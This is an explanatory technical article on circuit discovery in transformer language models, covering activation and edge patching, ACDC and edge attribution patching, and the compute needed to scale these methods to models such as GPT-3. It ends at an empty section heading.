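# Scaling circuit discovery to the largest transformer models, and its computational cost

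## What is a circuit, and how does patching find one?

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a neural network that produces one particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to use a trained model's weights and internal values to work out what procedure the model carries out. The networks studied here are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the steps that lead from a sentence to a prediction. A circuit is a claim about some of those steps, namely that certain components, connected in a certain way, account for how the model finishes a certain kind of sentence.

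Researchers developed the method on small models, where a full set of experiments can run on an ordinary computer in minutes. A larger model has more components to test, and each test takes more computation. The computation required is therefore the first obstacle to finding circuits in the models people actually use.

### The transformer as a graph

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the information at each position separately. Both read from the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each position, and add their results back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into logits.

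*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains what this design implies. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add up. Because the stream is only a sum, a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 30 directly, whatever the layers between them do. Multiplying the first head's output weights by the second head's input weights gives "virtual weights" that describe the link.

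This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLPs, and an edge carries one node's output into a later node's input. A node's input is the sum of everything that earlier layers have written, so every node has an edge to every node downstream of it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers of 12 heads and one MLP each, or 156 components in total. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count more than 32,000 edges between them. Researchers can also choose a finer graph, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that its nodes can be single neurons, or that each token position can have a separate node. A circuit is a subgraph, meaning a subset of the nodes and edges, that accounts for the model's behaviour on a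 task.

### Forward and backward passes

A forward pass is one run of the model from input text to output scores. A backward pass starts from a number computed on the output and works back through the layers, finding how much that number would change if each internal value changed slightly. These rates of change are called gradients.

By the usual rule, which Nanda also uses in *Attribution Patching*, a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. Going forward, a layer with weights *W* turns its input *x* into *Wx*. Going backward, the layer receives a gradient *g* for its output and computes two products, each taking as much computation as *Wx*: *W*ᵀ*g*, which passes the gradient to earlier layers, and *gx*ᵀ, which gives the gradient for the weights. Training needs both, but software that computes gradients only for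 internal values can skip the second, so two forward passes is a conservative estimate for circuit work.

### One behaviour, two prompts and a number

The standard example is indirect object identification. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model should predict "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and later work still uses the circuit they found as a reference.

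A metric turns the behaviour into a number. Here the metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, advise against using probability alone as the metric. A head that raises the scores of all names equally doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John, and its effect cancels out of the logit difference. Probability also cannot fall below zero. In one of their experiments, the right name's probability had already fallen to 0.03, so a head that lowered it further did not stand out by that metric, but it did by logit difference.

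Patching also needs a second prompt on which the model doesn't show the behaviour. The original is called the clean prompt, the altered version is the corrupted prompt, and together they form a prompt pair. Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John", replacing it with a third name so that the sentence continues "Sally gave a bottle of milk to". No name now repeats, so "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely and the logit difference falls to around zero.

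Patching can only find components that respond to whatever differs between the two prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out how the choice of corruption changes what a researcher finds. Adapted to Mary and John, their main cases are these:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching then traces |
|---|---|
| Mary and John, then Sally | Whether a name repeats at all |
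| Mary and John, then Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| Alice and John, then John | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| Alice and Bob, then Charlie | All components relevant to the task |

The choice of which names to corrupt can change how many of the relevant heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second mention of the giver's name, patching with the logit difference found one of the three heads that write the answer. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

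### Patching a head

In activation patching, the researcher first runs the model once on each prompt and stores the internal values. They then run the clean prompt again, replacing one value with its counterpart from the corrupted run and letting the rest of the model recompute. If the logit difference drops, the model was relying on that value. The first two passes can be reused for every component, but each component needs its own patched pass.

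Researchers can also patch a clean value into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) did this for every head in GPT-2 small at the last token, using prompt pairs that differed in both names. Patching head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) recovered 1.02 times the gap between the corrupted and clean scores. The model favoured the clean prompt's answer as strongly as in the clean run, even though everything before that head had processed a sentence about other people. Head 9.6 recovered 0.32 of the gap and head 10.0 recovered 0.11, while head 10.7 scored −0.54 because it pushed against the right answer. These figures can be negative or exceed 1, and they need not add up to 1.

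Wang and colleagues had already found that heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to into the output. This is why they are called Name Mover heads.

Head 9.9's clean output contains the results of all the clean computation before it, so the patch restores that earlier work along with the head's own. The patch therefore doesn't show that head 9.9 performs the task by itself. The head isn't indispensable either. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that are normally almost inactive took over the copying.

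Heimersheim and Nanda compare such backups to an OR gate. Restoring either component brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one has no effect while the other still works. When both components have to work, as in an AND gate, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does not bring it back. A sweep that only restores or only corrupts components can therefore miss real parts of the mechanism, regardless of how much compute it uses.

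### Patching an edge

Patching a head shows whether it matters, but not which later components use its output. Researchers patch edges to find that out. The input to a node *v* is the sum of the outputs *z*ᵤ of all earlier nodes *u*. Patching the edge from *u* to *v* replaces *z*ᵤ with its corrupted value *z*′ᵤ in that sum only, so every other node still receives *u*'s clean output.

Wang and colleagues used this method to find what makes the Name Movers attend to "Mary". For each earlier head, they corrupted only its contribution to the Name Movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Their version, path patching, also lets the contribution travel through MLPs, and their corrupted sentences used three unrelated names. Patching any one of four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) clearly reduced the logit difference. When all four were patched together, the Name Movers attended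 more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The signal on these edges therefore keeps the Name Movers from attending to the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues called the four heads S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

Repeating the procedure backwards from the output identified 26 heads in seven groups. Early heads detect that "John" has occurred before, the S-Inhibition heads pass this on to the last position, and the Name Movers copy the other name.

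A circuit built this way rests on many measurements made one at a time, but a head's effect might change when another head is altered too. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) tested this by altering the S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads together. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest shift within a run was typically 17.4%. The experiment set the Name Mover's output by hand, so it tested how the two heads' outputs combine in the final score, but not the query edge.

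Their mathematical analysis, however, shows that one-at-a-time patching can miss many of the ways the score could depend on the components. For components joined by simple linear connections, and counting dependence up to cubic terms, it cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of the space of possible dependences with two components, and 71.4% with five.

### Faithfulness, completeness and overlap

Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, the obvious check is to switch off everything else. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt but send corrupted values along every edge outside the circuit. Let *m* be the metric in that run, and let *b* and *b*′ be the whole model's scores on the clean and the corrupted prompt. Then

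faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's score, and 0 means it scores no better than the full model does on the corrupted prompt. If the full model scores 3.56 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, a circuit that scores 3.10 has a faithfulness of 0.87. Wang and colleagues also obtained 87% for their 26 heads, but they replaced activations in the rest of the model with average values instead of values from a paired prompt. Researchers still dispute which version is best.

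A circuit that outscores the full model performs the task well but describes the model poorly. For example, when Wang and colleagues removed the two heads in their GPT-2 small circuit that push against the right answer, the circuit's score rose to 4.07, above the full model's.

A faithful circuit can also leave out relevant parts of the model. If a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough on its own, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but omits the other. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete if it and the full model still behave alike when the same components are removed from both. Formally, the gap |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every subset *K* of the circuit, where *F* is the average logit difference, *M* is the model and *C* is the circuit.

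The 26-head circuit passed the completeness test when *K* was a random set of heads or one whole group. It failed when *K* came from a search for damaging combinations, with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Testing every *K* is infeasible because even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The two criteria can also give different results. A smaller circuit without the backup and opposing heads scored within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit's 0.46, but knocking out groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

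Another test, overlap, counts how many of a circuit's nodes or edges also appear in a circuit that researchers have already worked out by hand. Conmy and colleagues evaluated automatic methods largely in this way. The comparison is convenient, but it requires a known circuit and inherits any gaps in it. It also treats all errors alike, even though losing one edge may cut the only route to the output while losing another has no effect. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits with similarly high overlap could differ in faithfulness, and concluded that overlap cannot substitute for measuring faithfulness.

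### Why look in larger models

GPT-2 small is convenient to study, but hardly anyone now uses it for practical work. The case for understanding a model's internals is strongest for models in wide use because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, the makers and users of large models still discover abilities in them years after training, some of them harmful.

Small models also lack many behaviours, and a model has no circuit for something it cannot do. Hanna and colleagues left several published tasks out of their tests because GPT-2 small could not do them. Even when the task was to name the category that diamonds belong to, they had to discard the prompts on which the model did poorly.

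Researchers also can't assume that a circuit found in a small model carries over to a larger one. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next size up. They again found that only a few heads wrote directly to the answer, but some of these heads attended to neither of the two names.

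## What does it cost to test every connection one at a time?

If researchers can't assume that a small model's circuit carries over to a large one, they have to search the large model itself. The most direct method is to patch every edge in turn. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), activation patching with *n* prompts and *k* components requires on the order of *nk* forward passes. The total compute for an edge search is therefore the number of edges times the number of prompt pairs times the compute for one pass.

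### Counting the edges

In a model with *L* layers, each containing *H* attention heads and one MLP, every head and every MLP is a node. The token embeddings, which start the residual stream, together count as one more node, and so do the final logits.

An attention head computes queries, keys and values from the residual stream. The queries and keys together determine which positions the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. An earlier node can affect any of the three without affecting the others, so it has three separate edges to each later head. MLPs and the logits each have only one input.

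By the time layer *ℓ* begins, the embeddings and all the heads and MLPs of the previous layers have written to the stream. That makes 1 + (*ℓ* − 1)(*H* + 1) nodes. Adding this up over all the layers gives

*S* = *L* + (*H* + 1)*L*(*L* − 1)/2

Each head has three edges from every node that wrote before its layer, which makes 3*HS* edges into heads. Each MLP reads the same nodes once, plus the *H* heads of its own layer, which makes *S* + *LH*. The logits read the embeddings and every head and MLP, which makes 1 + *L*(*H* + 1). The total is

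*E* = 3*HS* + (*S* + *LH*) + 1 + *L*(*H* + 1)

For GPT-2 small, *L* and *H* are both 12, so *S* is 870. The formula gives 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491 edges, the number Hanna and colleagues report. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 in the same model. Their count is higher by 432, or three for each of the 144 heads, which suggests that they also count the links from a head's query, key and value to the head itself. The same adjustment reproduces their totals of 1,377 and 305 for two smaller models without MLPs.

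In a large model, nearly all the edges lead into heads, and *E* is close to 1.5(*LH*)². Doubling the total number of heads therefore roughly quadruples the number of edges.

### From edges to computation

GPT-3 dates from 2020, but OpenAI published the figures needed to work out how much computation the tests would take. The model has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, each with 96 attention heads. The formula gives 127,876,753 edges, or about 128 million.

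A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. For a 15-token prompt, roughly the length of the sentence about Mary and John, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 5.3 × 10¹² operations. The table compares GPT-3 with two sizes of GPT-2, assuming prompts of this length and 1,000 prompt pairs, the number Hanna and colleagues generated for indirect object identification.

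| Model | Layers × heads | Edges | Operations per pass | Operations for all edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 32,491 | 3.7 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 × 25 | 2.2 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-3 | 96 × 96 | 128 million | 5.3 × 10¹² | 6.7 × 10²³ |

OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Measuring the effect of every edge on one simple task would take roughly twice as many. The sweep would run 128 million × 1,000 × 15 tokens through the model, or about 1.9 trillion, which is more than six times the 300 billion tokens used in training. Each token would take only a third as much computation as in training, because there is no backward pass.

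A processor that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 20 minutes to test every connection in GPT-2 small, 12 days in GPT-2 XL and 213 years in GPT-3. Real runs on small models are slower because much of their time goes to overhead. Hanna and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small for six tasks, but lacked the computing power to do so when they repeated their experiments on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B.

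All these totals are estimates based on the models' dimensions, not measurements. They assume a full forward pass for every edge and every prompt pair. They leave out the computation for comparing token positions inside the attention heads, which is small for short prompts but increases the total for long ones. They also assume that every token passes through every weight, so mixture-of-experts models need a different count.

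Researchers choose how many prompt pairs to use. With 50 pairs instead of 1,000, the GPT-3 sweep would take about 3.4 × 10²² operations, a tenth of the training compute. A company that trains such models might be able to afford that once, but the sweep would still cover only one behaviour and one kind of corruption.

### Reusing the layers before the patch

Running a full pass for every edge is wasteful. Patching something in layer 80 changes nothing in the first 79 layers, so their values from the clean run can be reused. Khemais (2026), in *Cost Accounting for Reactive Computational Graphs*, worked out how much a sweep saves by keeping those values and recomputing only what lies downstream of the patch. Standard software reruns the whole model each time.

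The speed-up is 1 divided by the average share of the computation that lies downstream. For heads or MLPs spread evenly over the layers, that share is a half, so the sweep runs twice as fast. The factor changes if the model's computation is concentrated near one end. Bookkeeping can also reduce it. For a small graph of 412 nodes, Khemais calculated a ceiling of about 1.79 instead of 2. In two transformer sweeps on GPUs, the measured speed-up was within 1.3% of the speed-up predicted without overheads.

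The same rule gives a larger saving for edges. Patching an edge changes only the input of the node that receives it, so everything before the receiving node can stay as it was. Nodes near the end of the model also receive more edges, because more nodes have written to the stream before them. Let *t* be the depth of the receiving node, from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. The number of edges arriving at depth *t* is proportional to *t*, and the share of the model left to recompute is 1 − *t*. The average share is then

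∫*t*(1 − *t*)d*t* / ∫*t* d*t* = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3

This brings the GPT-3 sweep down to about 2.2 × 10²³ operations, or 70% of the training compute.

The two-thirds saving applies equally to small models, so it doesn't change how fast the compute grows with model size. The sweep takes about 5.6 million times as much compute on GPT-3 as on GPT-2 small, although GPT-3 has only 1,400 times as many parameters. Between these two models, compute grows somewhat faster than the square of the parameter count.

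### ACDC, step by step

A sweep of this kind produces a list of edge scores, and the researcher still has to turn them into a circuit. Conmy and colleagues combined the two jobs in an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC, which starts from the whole graph and cuts edges away:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all the internal values. Choose a threshold τ.
2. Put the nodes in reverse order, from the logits back to the embeddings.
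3. At the current node, take one incoming edge and send the corrupted value along it. All the edges cut so far also stay corrupted. Run the model on the clean prompts.
4. If the output moves further from the full model's output by less than τ, cut the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then go on to the next node.

To compare outputs, ACDC normally uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the full model gives token *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and the reduced graph gives it *q*ᵢ, the divergence is the sum of *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Writing *G* for the full model and *H* here for the graph as cut so far, the rule in step 4 is to cut an edge *e* if

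*D*(*G* ‖ *H* without *e*) − *D*(*G* ‖ *H*) < τ

The algorithm can use a task metric such as the logit difference instead, but it then tends to favour circuits that outperform the model.

Working in reverse order lets a program reuse the early layers' values from the clean run throughout the search, because when ACDC reaches a node, it has cut edges only into that node and later ones. The order also lets ACDC skip the edges into any node that has lost all its routes to the output, since that node cannot affect the result. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the procedure, ACDC tests the edges into a node only if it has kept an edge leading out of that node.

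Unlike a sweep that tests each edge on the intact model, ACDC removes edges permanently as it goes. When two heads back each other up, as in an OR gate, the sweep scores both as unimportant. ACDC cuts whichever it tests first, then keeps the other because it is now necessary.

This also means the result can depend on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues normally test a node's inputs from later layers to earlier ones, and in one of their tasks a different order changed the result.

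ACDC is also slow because each decision depends on the ones before it, so the tests have to run largely in sequence. The tests in an ordinary sweep are independent, and a researcher can spread them over a thousand machines. At a tenth of a second each, 128 million ACDC tests would take 148 days if none could be skipped, regardless of how many machines were available.

After an ordinary sweep, the researcher can sort the scores and read off a circuit of any size. ACDC needs a new run for each threshold τ, because changing τ changes which edges are missing during later tests. Comparisons of the method typically try about twenty thresholds, which multiplies the number of runs by about twenty.

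### What ACDC found

One of the test tasks, Greater-Than, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 17. Earlier researchers had worked out the circuit for this task by hand and described five types of component in it. ACDC recovered all five types. It kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the circuit found by hand.

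On indirect object identification, ACDC with a threshold of 0.0575 kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified, but it missed the heads that make the right answer less likely. With a threshold of 0.00398, ACDC found those heads, but the circuit grew to 443 edges and included several heads that the earlier work had not mentioned. When ACDC used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, it did not recover those heads at any threshold.

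Conmy and colleagues also measured how well ACDC separates the edges of a known circuit from the rest. Their score, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. When it used the KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87 on indirect object identification and 0.85 on Greater-Than. When it used the tasks' own metrics, it scored 0.59 on indirect object identification and 0.46, below chance, on Greater-Than.

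The choice of replacement values mattered just as much in two tiny transformers whose correct circuits are certain because a compiler built the models from known programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros, but scored 0.68 on one and 0.20 on the other when it used values from corrupted prompts.

On this evidence, ACDC can find a good outline of a circuit, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't know in advance which metric, threshold and replacement values to trust. Trying several of each multiplies an already large amount of computation.

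### Minutes or hours

The published running times for ACDC on GPT-2 small range from minutes to hours. Conmy and colleagues report 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 GPU for the nine-head circuit, using 50 examples. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) compares this figure with 5 seconds for its own method, which doesn't use patching. The 8-minute run was short partly because it treated each head as having a single input instead of separate queries, keys and values. This reduces the formula's 3*HS* to *HS* and gives GPT-2 small only 11,611 edges. The high threshold also shortened the run, since a search that cuts most edges early has fewer nodes left to examine. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

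Other groups also report longer times. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that ACDC often took hours per circuit on an A100, even though they looked only for heads, not edges. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that a run on indirect object identification with a low threshold of 0.001 took 99 minutes and 18 seconds.

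*PAHQ* aims to speed up each patched pass by storing numbers less precisely. Using 8 bits instead of 32 throughout the model lowered the AUC for indirect object identification from 0.98 to 0.53, because the effect of a single edge is often so small that it disappears in rounding. (The 0.98 is for ordinary ACDC, whose original paper reported 0.87.) *PAHQ* therefore keeps full precision for the head under test and lowers it everywhere else. This gave an AUC of 0.96 and cut the time to 20 minutes and 36 seconds.

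That is nearly five times as fast but slightly less accurate. As with reusing early layers, the speedup is roughly a constant factor, and Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive patching remains impractical for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

Running time also limits how detailed a circuit can be. Conmy and colleagues applied ACDC to a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. One head in this model does two jobs, each at a different token position. Showing this with ACDC would have required separate nodes for each position, which the researchers avoided because the prompts were long and the search would have become much slower. Since the residual stream keeps positions apart, splitting even a 15-token prompt this way gives about 15 times as many edges to test.

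### Quadratic growth, not exponential

The number of passes ACDC requires grows with the square of the number of nodes. ACDC visits each node once and tests each of its incoming edges at most once. Among *n* nodes there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has at most three edges. Wang, Yang and colleagues also describe ACDC's complexity as quadratic. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) wrongly write in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Their own method, edge attribution patching, needs only a fixed number of passes.

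If an algorithm tried every possible circuit, the number of tests would grow exponentially with the number of nodes. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, counting the embeddings and the logits, which form about 4 × 10⁴⁷ subsets. ACDC avoids that search by never reconsidering an edge it has cut.

The *PAHQ* timings fit this account. Ordinary ACDC took 4 minutes and 3 seconds on a four-layer model without MLPs and 99 minutes and 18 seconds on GPT-2 small, about 25 times as long. GPT-2 small has 24 times as many edges, by Conmy and colleagues' counts. A two-layer model took 28 seconds, somewhat less than its 305 edges would predict. These are only three models, all small enough for overheads to dominate, but if runtime grew exponentially with the number of nodes, it would have increased far more between the four-layer model's 34 nodes and GPT-2 small's 158.

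Exponential growth would rule out ACDC on any model much larger than GPT-2 small, however much compute was available. With quadratic growth, a researcher can calculate the compute needed beforehand and decide whether a particular model is feasible. Syed and colleagues judged that patching every edge took too much compute even on GPT-2 small, but Hanna and colleagues did it within a few months.

### When every neuron is a node

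So far each MLP has counted as one node, but an MLP in a large model contains tens of thousands of neurons, and a researcher may want to know which of them matter and at which token. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts each neuron at each token position as a separate node. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022, then has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

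Patching each connection requires its own forward pass. At two operations per parameter per token, one pass over the prompt takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, and testing every connection takes about 3.9 × 10²³. Even for a single prompt pair, that is more computation than training GPT-3 took. Recomputing only the layers after each patch would halve the total. Averaging over many prompt pairs would increase it again, by a factor that Kramár and colleagues note can be large.

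This covers only the nodes, not the connections between them. Chinchilla has about 2.6 million neurons before they are split by position, and these form more than 3 trillion pairs, most of them in different layers. Researchers don't have enough compute to patch every connection between neurons even once, so they need a faster way to choose which ones to patch.

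## How can gradients score every connection at once?

A gradient is a rate of change, so it can predict the effect of a patch without running the model again. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the metric's gradient by the change that a patch would make on each edge. Three passes per prompt pair are enough to score every edge in the model this way.

### From a patch to a slope

Suppose an edge runs from node *u* to node *v*, and *v* receives an input *x* on the clean prompt. Patching the edge changes this input to *x* + δ, where δ = *z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ is the difference between *u*'s corrupted and clean outputs. Let *m*(*x*) be the metric when *v* receives *x* and the nodes after *v* respond to its output. The true effect of the patch is *m*(*x* + δ) − *m*(*x*).

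A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve *m* with the straight line that touches it at *x*:

*m*(*x* + δ) ≈ *m*(*x*) + δ · *g*ᵥ

Here *g*ᵥ is the gradient of the metric at *v*'s input, with one entry for each number in that input. The dot stands for a dot product: multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add up the results. Subtracting *m*(*x*) leaves the estimated effect of the patch:

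EAP score of (*u*, *v*) = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · *g*ᵥ

Both vectors are as wide as the residual stream. Each token has its own pair, and the score sums the products over all tokens. A negative score predicts that corrupting the edge would lower the metric, so the edge supports the behaviour. When choosing a circuit, researchers usually rank edges by absolute score, because edges that work against the behaviour are also part of the mechanism.

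The gradient must include only the effect that runs through *v*. If the residual stream itself changed, every later node would read the change. Nanda suggests picturing a copy of the stream that only *v* reads, and taking the gradient at that copy. An attention head needs three copies, one each for its queries, keys and values.

The score would be exact if the metric were linear in *v*'s input. Transformers are not linear, but patching a single edge changes only one of the many terms that add up to *v*'s input. Nanda therefore expected the linear approximation to be more plausible for edges than for whole components.

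### Why three passes are enough

A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every *z*′ᵤ. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives every *z*ᵤ, and a backward pass from the clean metric gives every *g*ᵥ.

One backward pass is enough because all the edges into *v* feed the same sum. The same small increase in any node's contribution therefore has the same effect on *v*'s input. Syed and colleagues show that the gradient for each of these edges is thus the gradient at *v*'s input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, but they combine only 157 source outputs with 445 destination inputs. The passes supply a vector for each output and input, and the dot product of an edge's two vectors gives its score.

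Suppose, for example, that two sources, A and B, each write two numbers. The destination adds the first numbers together, adds the second numbers together, and multiplies the two totals to get the metric. On the clean prompt, A writes (3, 1) and B writes (0, 1), so the totals are (3, 2) and the metric is 6. The metric rises by 2 per unit increase in the first total and by 3 per unit increase in the second, so the gradient is (2, 3).

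| | Edge from A | Edge from B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Corrupted output | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Change | (−2, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| EAP score | (−2 × 2) + (−1 × 3) = −7 | (−1 × 2) + (0 × 3) = −2 |
| Input after a real patch | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| True effect | 1 − 6 = −5 | 4 − 6 = −2 |

B's score is exact because B changes only one of the two totals, and the product is linear in each total. A changes both, and the gradient leaves out the interaction between the two changes, which is (−2) × (−1) = 2. EAP gets the size of A's effect wrong but still ranks A above B. A third source would need one more dot product but no more passes.

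EAP scores are also additive. The two scores sum to −9, which is exactly the gradient's estimate for corrupting the destination's whole input. True effects need not be additive. The effects of corrupting each edge separately sum to −7, but corrupting both together changes the metric by −6.

### From attribution patching to EAP

Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in February and March 2022, after his teammate Chris Olah suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. Kramár and colleagues credit earlier papers, from 2016 and 2017, with suggesting the same kind of first-order expansion to estimate a component's effect.

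Nanda's version patched clean values into the corrupted run, so it took the gradient on the corrupted prompt. The write-up started with single components such as heads, then gave the formula for edges and applied it to pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. Most pairs scored close to zero, and the highest-scoring ones included some of the known connections for indirect object identification, such as those from the S-Inhibition heads to the queries of Name Mover head 9.9.

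Nanda meant the method to generate hypotheses, which a researcher would then check with real patches. Wrongly flagging an unimportant component does little harm, because the check will reveal the mistake. Missing an important one is worse, because nobody will check it.

In 2023, Syed, Rager and Conmy turned the edge formula into an automatic search called EAP. Syed and Rager had first proposed combining attribution patching with ACDC, and Conmy, who had led the work on ACDC, advised them to score edges instead of nodes. EAP averages each edge's absolute score over a set of prompt pairs, then keeps the *k* edges with the highest averages. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling out when an edge helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

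### Three known circuits

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which earlier researchers had found circuits by hand. The tasks were indirect object identification and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and completing Python documentation strings (docstrings) in the four-layer model that Conmy and colleagues had used.

For every possible *k*, they calculated the share of the known circuit's edges that EAP kept and the share of other edges it kept by mistake. Plotting the first share against the second gives an ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC. One set of EAP scores is enough to draw the whole curve.

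EAP had the largest area under the curve on indirect object identification and Greater-Than. On docstrings, ACDC did better than EAP when it used the KL divergence. EAP could not use the KL divergence, which has zero gradient on the clean run, so it used each task's own metric. EAP did best on average across the tasks.

The spread of the scores may explain why docstrings were harder. On indirect object identification, the scores of edges in the known circuit had a standard deviation of 0.14, about 17 times that of the other edges. Only six edges outside the circuit scored beyond ±0.25. The ratio of standard deviations was about 12 on Greater-Than. On docstrings it was less than 4, so the two groups overlapped more.

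The signs of the scores also made sense. On indirect object identification, edges from the Name Mover heads had negative scores on average, meaning that corrupting them should hurt performance, while edges from the heads that push against the right answer had positive scores.

The experiment shows that EAP can recover much of what researchers had found by hand, with far less computation than ACDC, but not that the resulting circuits work. On indirect object identification, where EAP had beaten ACDC, Hanna and colleagues later found that the faithfulness of EAP's circuits levelled off at about 0.6. Circuits they built from real patching scores soon exceeded 0.8.

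### Weak agreement with real patching

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the true effects of patching on the docstring model, which was small enough for them to patch every edge. The scores accounted for only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27), which is surprisingly little for a method meant to approximate patching. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues read as a sign that EAP overestimates effects by a factor of about two.

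Most of the disagreement between EAP scores and true effects is scatter in both directions, and the slope alone doesn't show that EAP uniformly overestimates. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the true effects and divided by the spread of the EAP scores. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, which is close to the slope, so the two spreads must be almost equal. On average, edges with a high EAP score had true effects about half as large, and edges with a large true effect had EAP scores about half as large.

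Some edges had badly inflated scores. For one of them, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the value from clean to corrupted and measured the metric along the way. The effect rose steeply at first and then flattened, while EAP's linear estimate kept rising at the initial rate. Two other outliers behaved the same way. All these edges started at the token embeddings, and the researchers suspect that a blend of two tokens' embeddings is an abnormal input for the model.

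Nanda had already seen that accuracy depends on what the patch changes. In GPT-2 small, the approximation worked well for the outputs of heads and of most layers, but badly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP. He suspected that the cause was LayerNorm, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each component uses it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this with a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Attribution patching on the residual stream was no more accurate in this version than in the original model.

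Zhang and Wang (2026) give a more general explanation in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, a study of heads and neurons in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They found that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component, as these respond to the change. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. It is therefore hard to judge whether a component's score is trustworthy by looking at that component alone.

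Good agreement between estimated and true effects in one model does not guarantee it in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is too low to distinguish from chance.

### Why the ranking can still be useful

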